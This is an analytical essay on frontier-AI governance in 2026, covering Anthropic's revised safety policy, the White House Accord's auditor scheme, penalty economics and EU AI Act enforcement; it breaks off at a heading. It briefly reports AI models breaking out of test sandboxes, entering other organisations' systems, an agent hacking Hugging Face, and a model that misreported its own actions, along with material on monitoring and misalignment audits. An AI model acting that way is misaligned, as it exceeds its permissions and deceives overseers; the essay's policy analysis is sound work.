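Anthropic rewrote the core of its safety policy in February 2026 and gave several reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Thresholds had proved hard to apply, because a model could pass every quick test of biological knowledge without anyone being able to show that it would help someone make a weapon. Governments had also moved slowly. And a company could not meet the strictest requirements alone; one report had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

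Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the case that worries people most, in which several companies are equally advanced and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

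Some later changes tightened the policy. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, after struggling to define it. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Outside review is compulsory only for models that cross this threshold, so Anthropic can change when review is required by rewording the definition.

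### Models that companies held back

Companies whose safety promises are weak still sometimes hold back a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and use in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

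OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch is the best evidence so far that a developer's own standards can stop a commercial product. No regulator had ordered it, and the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, a quality customers pay for. OpenAI also made the reason public, which was embarrassing.

The cancellation is weaker evidence that written frameworks bind companies. The High and Critical thresholds concern what a model can do, while both of these tests concerned how it behaved. OpenAI seems to have applied an internal standard, so if it had released the model anyway, outsiders could not have pointed to a threshold it had ignored. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning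 run. The company was still working on a framework to turn this into rules.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to a private company making it. The objection would hold even if OpenAI always decided well, because the public has no say in who runs the company or how much risk its leaders accept.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed training by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the release instead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company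 could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. He also said that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to working on safety and security.

### Whether a company can afford to stop alone

The usual argument against relying on voluntary restraint is that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors. Suppose two developers would each gain 3 if both paused to improve their safeguards, but only 1 if neither did, because an accident would hurt them both. If just one pauses, it gains nothing and its rival gains 5. Each developer therefore gains more by carrying on, whether its rival pauses (5 rather than 3) or not (1 rather than 0). So both carry on and gain 1, although each would have gained 3 if both had paused.

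Anthropic is trying to escape this trap by promising to match careful competitors. If each company could be sure that the other would pause whenever it did, the choice would be between payoffs of 3 and 1, and both would pause. But each would need to know the other's actual safeguards, and companies guard that information closely. Anthropic admits in its policy that it will often lack the evidence to tell which situation it is in.

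Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued. It argues that careless developers would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but it is a convenient argument that almost any developer could make about itself. It also assumes that a pause would not influence rivals, customers or governments. Anthropic concedes in the same document that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

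Investors' response to the November delay is a small piece of evidence on the other side. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. Perhaps investors thought a safer model would be worth more, or that a six-week delay would cost little. The rise is a poor guide to what would happen if a company stopped for a year while its rivals kept releasing better models.

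Defenders of company policies also argue that the policies were partly meant to prompt action by other companies and legislators. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, says that one goal was to make developers treat safeguards as urgent by tying them to the next model. Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its policy and that legislators would then build on it. The company reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the EU later began to require such documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fitted the Californian and European rules.

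Legislators had the working examples that Schuett and colleagues thought they would need before writing detailed rules. But they copied the duty to have a framework more readily than the promise to stop. Anthropic dropped its unconditional version of that promise five months after California's governor signed SB 53. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the British research institute GovAI, warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It still argues that an honest account of a company's limits is better than promises the company would not keep.

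In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the idea that a careful company can lead a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. He admits that this method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He now wants legislation as well, including compulsory risk assessments and limits on using AI to build more capable AI. One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own first.

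## The White House Accord of 2026: outside auditors and no penalty

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the leaders of six AI companies met President Trump and promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump posted on Truth Social. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of the same day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

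*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. September reports named Musk's company as xAI, while the White House listed it as SpaceX in December. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023, did not sign.

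### Four layers of control

Under the accord, each company should have internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. The controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep the model from breaking into computer systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An external auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

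Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet. One control might be software that blocks any outside connection and alerts an engineer if the model attempts one. The internal team would stage an attempt to see whether the alarm went off, and the auditor would independently repeat the test. If the alarm had been broken for a month, the board committee should hear about it and ask for proof of the repair.

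The example is realistic. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments.

Banks have long used a similar arrangement, called the three lines of defence. Some staff take risks, a separate department monitors them, and internal auditors check both. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that this had given banks a false sense of security, partly because the people doing the checking lacked the status to challenge those who made the money. AI companies may have the same problem. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security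 months before the Hugging Face incident.

### What "morally binding" leaves out

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quoted a description of it as "almost like a constitution". Courts can usually enforce a constitution, but the accord created no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. No authority can fine a company for breaking it, and neither the auditor nor the government can use it to stop a release.

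If an auditor found that the controls on a new model had failed, the finding would go to the board committee. The company could then postpone the release, release the model and fix the fault later, or dispute the finding. Outsiders might never learn which it had done.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that if people used frontier models for harm, "we are going to nab them", and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. But failing to hire an auditor is not a crime that these agencies could pursue. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. That agency would be a more natural choice to pursue a developer that advertised an audit that never took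 place.

### The December deadlines

The accord gave no dates. Those came from a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force formally adopted its charter in October. On 3 December its leaders met the six companies and agreed on a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

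Each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have convened its independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

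Because the minimum standards are internal, each company can write its own. The companies agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so common standards may follow, but the companies would write those too. An auditor could truthfully report that a company met its standards even if those standards were weak.

The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could usefully spend January getting to know the company's systems, but if it spent the month advising on the standards, it would later have to judge its own advice.

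Still, some of the promises are easy to check because they have dates. In January anyone will be able to ask a company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be embarrassing, but it will be much harder to find out whether the auditor is any good.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when a company picks and pays the people who check it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

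The accord has an independent board committee but none of the other protections. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to examine only a few of them, and then issues a favourable report.

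There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

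The six AI companies could copy this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors, but it might not work as well for them. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the change in payment. A second team can also measure a chimney's smoke again and get a definite answer, whereas two competent auditors may disagree about whether a model is safe. And few organisations have the skill to audit a frontier model, so there would be few to choose from at random.

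### Access, reporting and accreditation

An auditor that sees only published documents can do little more than the outside researchers who grade companies on their disclosures. To test the controls itself, it needs the model before release, including a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. It also needs records of what the model did during training and internal use, reports of past incidents, and private conversations with staff. Companies have a legitimate reason to hesitate, because each outsider with access creates another opportunity for theft. They can reduce the risk by having auditors work on company premises and computers, but this also lets the company watch what the auditors look at.

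In June 2026 Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls the framework secretive. Government testers aren't paid by the developer, so they avoid one weakness of hired auditors. But if they keep their findings secret, the public can't tell how thorough they were.

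Under the accord, auditors report to the board committee. That is better than reporting to the managers who want to release the model, but directors of most companies answer mainly to shareholders, not to the people an accident might harm. An auditor could also send its findings to a regulator or publish a summary. Desai wants reports to state what the audit left out, because customers may otherwise read a narrow finding as approval of the whole system.

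The remaining problem is that nobody audits the auditors. Desai suggests minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent reviews of each auditor's work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it customers. Such a rule could also shut out small research groups that know more about models than accountants do. Desai accepts that audits need both kinds of expertise, and the gap in the accord exists even if Schellman would profit from filling it.

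Someone also has to check the accreditor. The accord has no equivalent of the arrangement in financial auditing, where a public board oversees the auditors and a government agency supervises the board.

### METR's review of Anthropic

The nearest working example of such an audit came three weeks after the accord, on 20 October 2026, when METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR examined whether the evidence supported this claim, and saw some material that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

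METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but it thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt is important, because a clean test result means little if the test would have missed the problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If they catch 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch only 20%, it lowers the chance to about 8%, so the tests have told us very little. (These numbers are invented.)

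METR's conclusion is also likely to go out of date. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the next, more capable model needs a new safety argument. An auditor hired under the accord would have to repeat the audit for each important model, but the December timetable doesn't schedule even the first one.

The review also shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

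METR's findings would be hard to turn into a pass or a fail, because METR agreed that the risk was low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic could accurately cite the first finding, and a critic could accurately cite the second. The accord calls for an auditor to assess whether the controls are working. If a company reports only a yes, readers will lose the kind of detail that was most useful in METR's review. METR also had no power to make Anthropic improve anything.

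### The case for a voluntary accord

On the day of the signing, the vice president said the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump argued that frontier models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into, and that developers had already done "tremendous self-policing". His first point has serious support, since Schuett and colleagues also doubted that officials had the expertise to write detailed rules.

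A voluntary agreement can also move faster than a law. The six companies are due to have auditors about three months after they signed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. If lawmakers had enacted those proposals, companies might now be spending money to comply with rules that no longer made sense. The accord also doesn't prevent legislation. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and the accord's text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

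The administration could also argue that outside auditors would make it easier for rivals to slow down together. Anthropic can keep its promise to match careful competitors only if it knows what their safeguards are. Auditors trusted by all six companies could confirm that each one had adequate protections without revealing how they worked. But the auditors would have to share their conclusions outside the company, and the accord only has them report to the board.

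If the models are too complex for government inspectors, they may also be too complex for the hired auditors the accord depends on. The government could recruit from the same small group of experts, though it would struggle to match the companies' salaries. When the companies policed themselves, their public accounts of how they kept their 2023 promises were patchy. The accord improves on those promises by requiring an outside check but, like them, it sets no penalty for companies that break it.

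Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. In Pascal's view, the harm from developers' unsafe decisions falls on the public. If that is right, an auditor's report to the board won't change much, because the company will still gain from taking the risk.

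### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress have tried to make safety checks compulsory. Supporters of a bill for mandatory safety reviews asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. One senator objected, which stopped the bill that day but gave little indication of how many others would have voted for it. A bill can still go through the ordinary, much slower process after an objection.

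Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a safety board and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. These fines would add the penalty that the accord lacks, but they may be too small. The imaginary developer in the first section stood to gain $40 million from releasing a model three months early. A single 90-day violation would cost it at most $22.5 million, so breaking the rule would be profitable even if the government were certain to catch it.

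A daily fine works better when the company can end the violation, for instance by letting in an auditor it had refused. It is of little use once a dangerous model's weights are public. Much would depend on whether the board could intervene before a release.

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The definition of a precursor therefore needs to be narrow enough to exclude ordinary products but broad enough to stop developers from legally getting close to superintelligence.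 Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI would be a priority in the next Congress.

Others want a federal framework that lets development continue. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint the same week, as Khan (2026) recounts in an annotated copy for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Among other things, the blueprint proposed a federal law based on recent and pending state laws, whereas earlier attempts in Congress sought to override state AI rules. OpenAI, which the law would cover, thus offered lawmakers a complete plan while they were still looking for one. The plan may be good, but relying on it would risk regulatory capture.

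### Borrowing from the electricity grid

American electricity companies have worked under both voluntary and compulsory standards. After a 1965 blackout in the Northeast, they set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write rules for keeping the grid stable. For decades it relied on persuasion and peer pressure to get companies to follow the rules.

On 14 August 2003, power lines belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, touched trees that the company had failed to trim. A software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

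Congress did this in 2005. Industry experts still draft the standards, and companies vote on them. NERC's board then sends them to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent government agency. FERC can approve a standard, which makes it binding, or send it back. It can't write one itself, but it can order NERC to address a specific problem. NERC and its regional partners audit the companies, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

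A similar law for AI would correct several faults in the accord. The companies would still contribute their technical knowledge, but a public agency could reject weak standards. The rules would cover developers that never signed, including Microsoft and Amazon. Auditors would work for the body that enforces the standards rather than the companies they audit. At $1 million a day, a 90-day violation would cost the imaginary developer $90 million. The chance of punishment would only have to be above about 44% to deter it from skipping the tests.

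Speed would be a problem. In April 2013 gunmen damaged a substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, but FERC didn't approve the standard until November, 19 months after the attack. Anthropic's safety policy has changed several times in a shorter period. An AI regulator would probably need the power to impose temporary rules while the industry drafted permanent ones.

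The two industries also have different incentives. Grid operators share one connected system, where a careless company can cut off its neighbours' power, so they want strict rules for everyone. Many utilities can also pass the cost of compliance on to customers through regulated prices. AI developers compete with one another, and a company that is behind may prefer standards loose enough to let it catch up. They share some interest in avoiding an accident that would turn the public against all of them, but each can hope that others will be careful.

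Engineers can also tell whether a grid is working by measuring its voltage and frequency from moment to moment, and after a blackout they can usually work out what failed. METR, by contrast, had access to some of Anthropic's private evidence and still could not be confident that the company's methods would detect a dangerous model. An agency that took over the accord's standards could make every developer use those methods, and fine any that refused, without knowing whether the methods worked. It would need to pay for research into better tests and, until they existed, have the power to hold back a model whose developer could not show that it was safe. Approving a reliability standard does not give FERC the power to hold back a company's next product.

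## The EU Code of Practice and the AI Office's power to fine

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the European Commission powers that the White House Accord lacks. The Commission can demand a developer's documents, test its models, restrict their sale and fine it. A department of the Commission called the AI Office does most of this work. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, so an American or Chinese developer can avoid it only by giving up a market of about 450 million people.

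### Duties in the Act, methods in the Code

The Act sets out the duties, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Both are addressed to "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists what every provider must do: keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act also bans some uses of AI, including, since 2 December 2026, apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

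Most of these duties are principles rather than detailed rules. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets out the duties for the most capable models. It requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and tests that reflect the "state of the art", but doesn't specify what is adequate or which tests to run.

The Code supplies some of the detail in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are meant for all providers, and the Safety and Security chapter is for the few with the most capable models. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office. Before releasing a model, it must look for ways the model could cause large-scale harm, test for them, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control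 over the model, and large-scale manipulation of people. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code appeared, so by signing the Code it agreed to consider part of that danger again.

The company then sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The company should also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or it cannot find qualified evaluators.

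The Code adds detail to the Act's requirements. For example, the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadlines. A signatory has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm.

The Code still lets each company decide how much risk is too much, as in the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described and the safety frameworks that companies already had. But a signatory has to explain its decision to the AI Office, which can test the model itself.

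### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office did not write the Code itself. In September 2024 it appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, among them AI companies, universities, campaign groups and copyright holders. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the participants worked in four groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess the risks of the most capable models, how to reduce those risks by technical means, and how companies should manage them.

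The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and revised each one after comments. The March version, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had 2 commitments for all providers and 16 more for those with the most capable models. The chairs had removed the previous draft's performance indicators and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, has 10 safety commitments in place of the 16. It was more than two months late, and Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it came out only three weeks before the duties took effect.

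Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that model providers had enjoyed privileged access. The chairs held separate workshops for providers, while most other participants attended large online meetings where they had little chance to speak. The Commission explained that it was providers who would have to follow the Code, and that all participants could read the workshop minutes. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

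This explains why the chairs met the companies separately, but it does not show whether the companies had too much influence. The evidence is mixed. Over successive drafts, the indicators disappeared and the number of commitments fell, although merging two commitments does not necessarily weaken either. But the final text kept outside evaluation and fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, and Meta, one of the providers with access to the workshops, rejected it.

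### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports its complaints that the rules hold back innovation and that Europe's approach to AI is mistaken. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

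A company that refuses the Code still has to obey the Act. Meta must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. For example, a non-signatory that uses its own method to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks has to describe the method and persuade officials that it is good enough, rather than simply pointing to the Code. The Commission's guidelines suggest comparing such methods with the Code, and warn that non-signatories may get more requests for information.

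Signing brings other advantages. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The same article reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused and still sells in Europe, so "forcing" is too strong, but the Commission did make refusal less convenient.

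The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the Code, and signing the Code doesn't create a contract. But a signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest way of proving that it has complied with the Act.

### From a letter to a ban

The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

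The AI Office's powers resemble the enforcement pyramid, with talk at the bottom. At each of the first three steps, the office may start a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a formal demand. A Commission official promised providers a "constructive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

The first formal step is a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

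If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Stieffatre, in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, reports that the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on such an alert.

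The procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let evaluators ask for the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off the logs that would show what the evaluators looked at. This removes a weakness of audits on company premises, where the developer can watch the auditor work.

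The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but cannot choose one, whereas under the White House Accord each developer hires its own auditor.

The Commission can next use Article 93 to request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before requesting that a provider reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a serious and well-supported concern. The AI Office therefore needs evaluators to use this power, even when a company's own documents are worrying. A company can also offer its own remedy during the dialogue, and if the Commission accepts, it can make the commitment legally binding and close the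 matter.

An evaluation could take months, so the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. To order them, the Commission needs only preliminary grounds for thinking that the company has broken the Act.

### What a fine would cost

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the Act, fails to answer a request properly, denies access to a model or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million.

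Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so that the maximum fine F is €600 million. By skipping tests the Act requires, it could release a model three months early and gain €150 million. As before, p is the chance of punishment, and breaking the rule pays if the gain G is greater than p × F. The break-even chance is:

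p = G ÷ F = €150 million ÷ €600 million = 25%

If the developer thinks the chance of punishment is only 10%, the expected penalty is €60 million and it does better to skip the tests. At 40% the expected penalty is €240 million, and it does better to run them.

The actual fine would probably be below the maximum, because the Commission must keep it proportionate and take account of any promises under the Code. If the fine were €200 million, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 75%. Basing the maximum on the previous year's turnover also helps fast-growing companies. If the developer's turnover has doubled since then, the maximum is 1.5% of its current turnover.

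At the other extreme, a start-up with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, or 15% of its sales. If it could gain €20 million from a breach, even the certainty of that fine would not deter it. This matters most when a small company publishes its model's weights, because nobody can withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

For a large company, losing the European market could cost more than the fine. If the developer with a turnover of €20 billion makes a quarter of its sales in the EU, just over six weeks off the market would cost it €600 million in revenue. But Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, and the Act punishes refusal with another fine under Article 101. A developer willing to pay could keep selling, at least for a time, but it would have to defy the Commission openly, which its business customers might not tolerate.

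### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers three weeks after it gained them, when it sent out requests for information. Reports disagree about the date, but 24 August is better supported. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also fits Euractiv's article of 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mills (2026) gives 1 September in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, but that appears to be the day the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing, which TIC's en la Web describes in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

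Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, particularly those that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. So most of the companies in this often-repeated figure may have received no questions about dangerous capabilities.

The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Mätzler adds that the document was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without being fined, but may not give a misleading answer. The AI Act's wording seems stricter, since it allows a fine for failing to comply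 with a request. In practice, according to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering.

It is less clear when OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests. In August Virkkunen said that some providers had not needed one because the Commission was already in close contact with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in mid-September that the Commission would not say whether the two companies had received any. On 14 October Euronews reported that both had, after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model entered three organisations' systems. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that one topic of the requests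 was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine under Article 101, no formal evaluation under Article 92 and no order to withdraw a general-purpose model. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier had warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases and said providers should "get their house in order". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission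 could demand it, so the test shows little about what would happen if a developer refused access.

Four months is a short time to judge an enforcement system. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission imposed its first fine, €120 million on the social network X, in December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings. But AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a fine that took two years would concern a model few people still used. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, two other campaign groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond requests for information and use the remaining powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

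### Whether the Act covers testing

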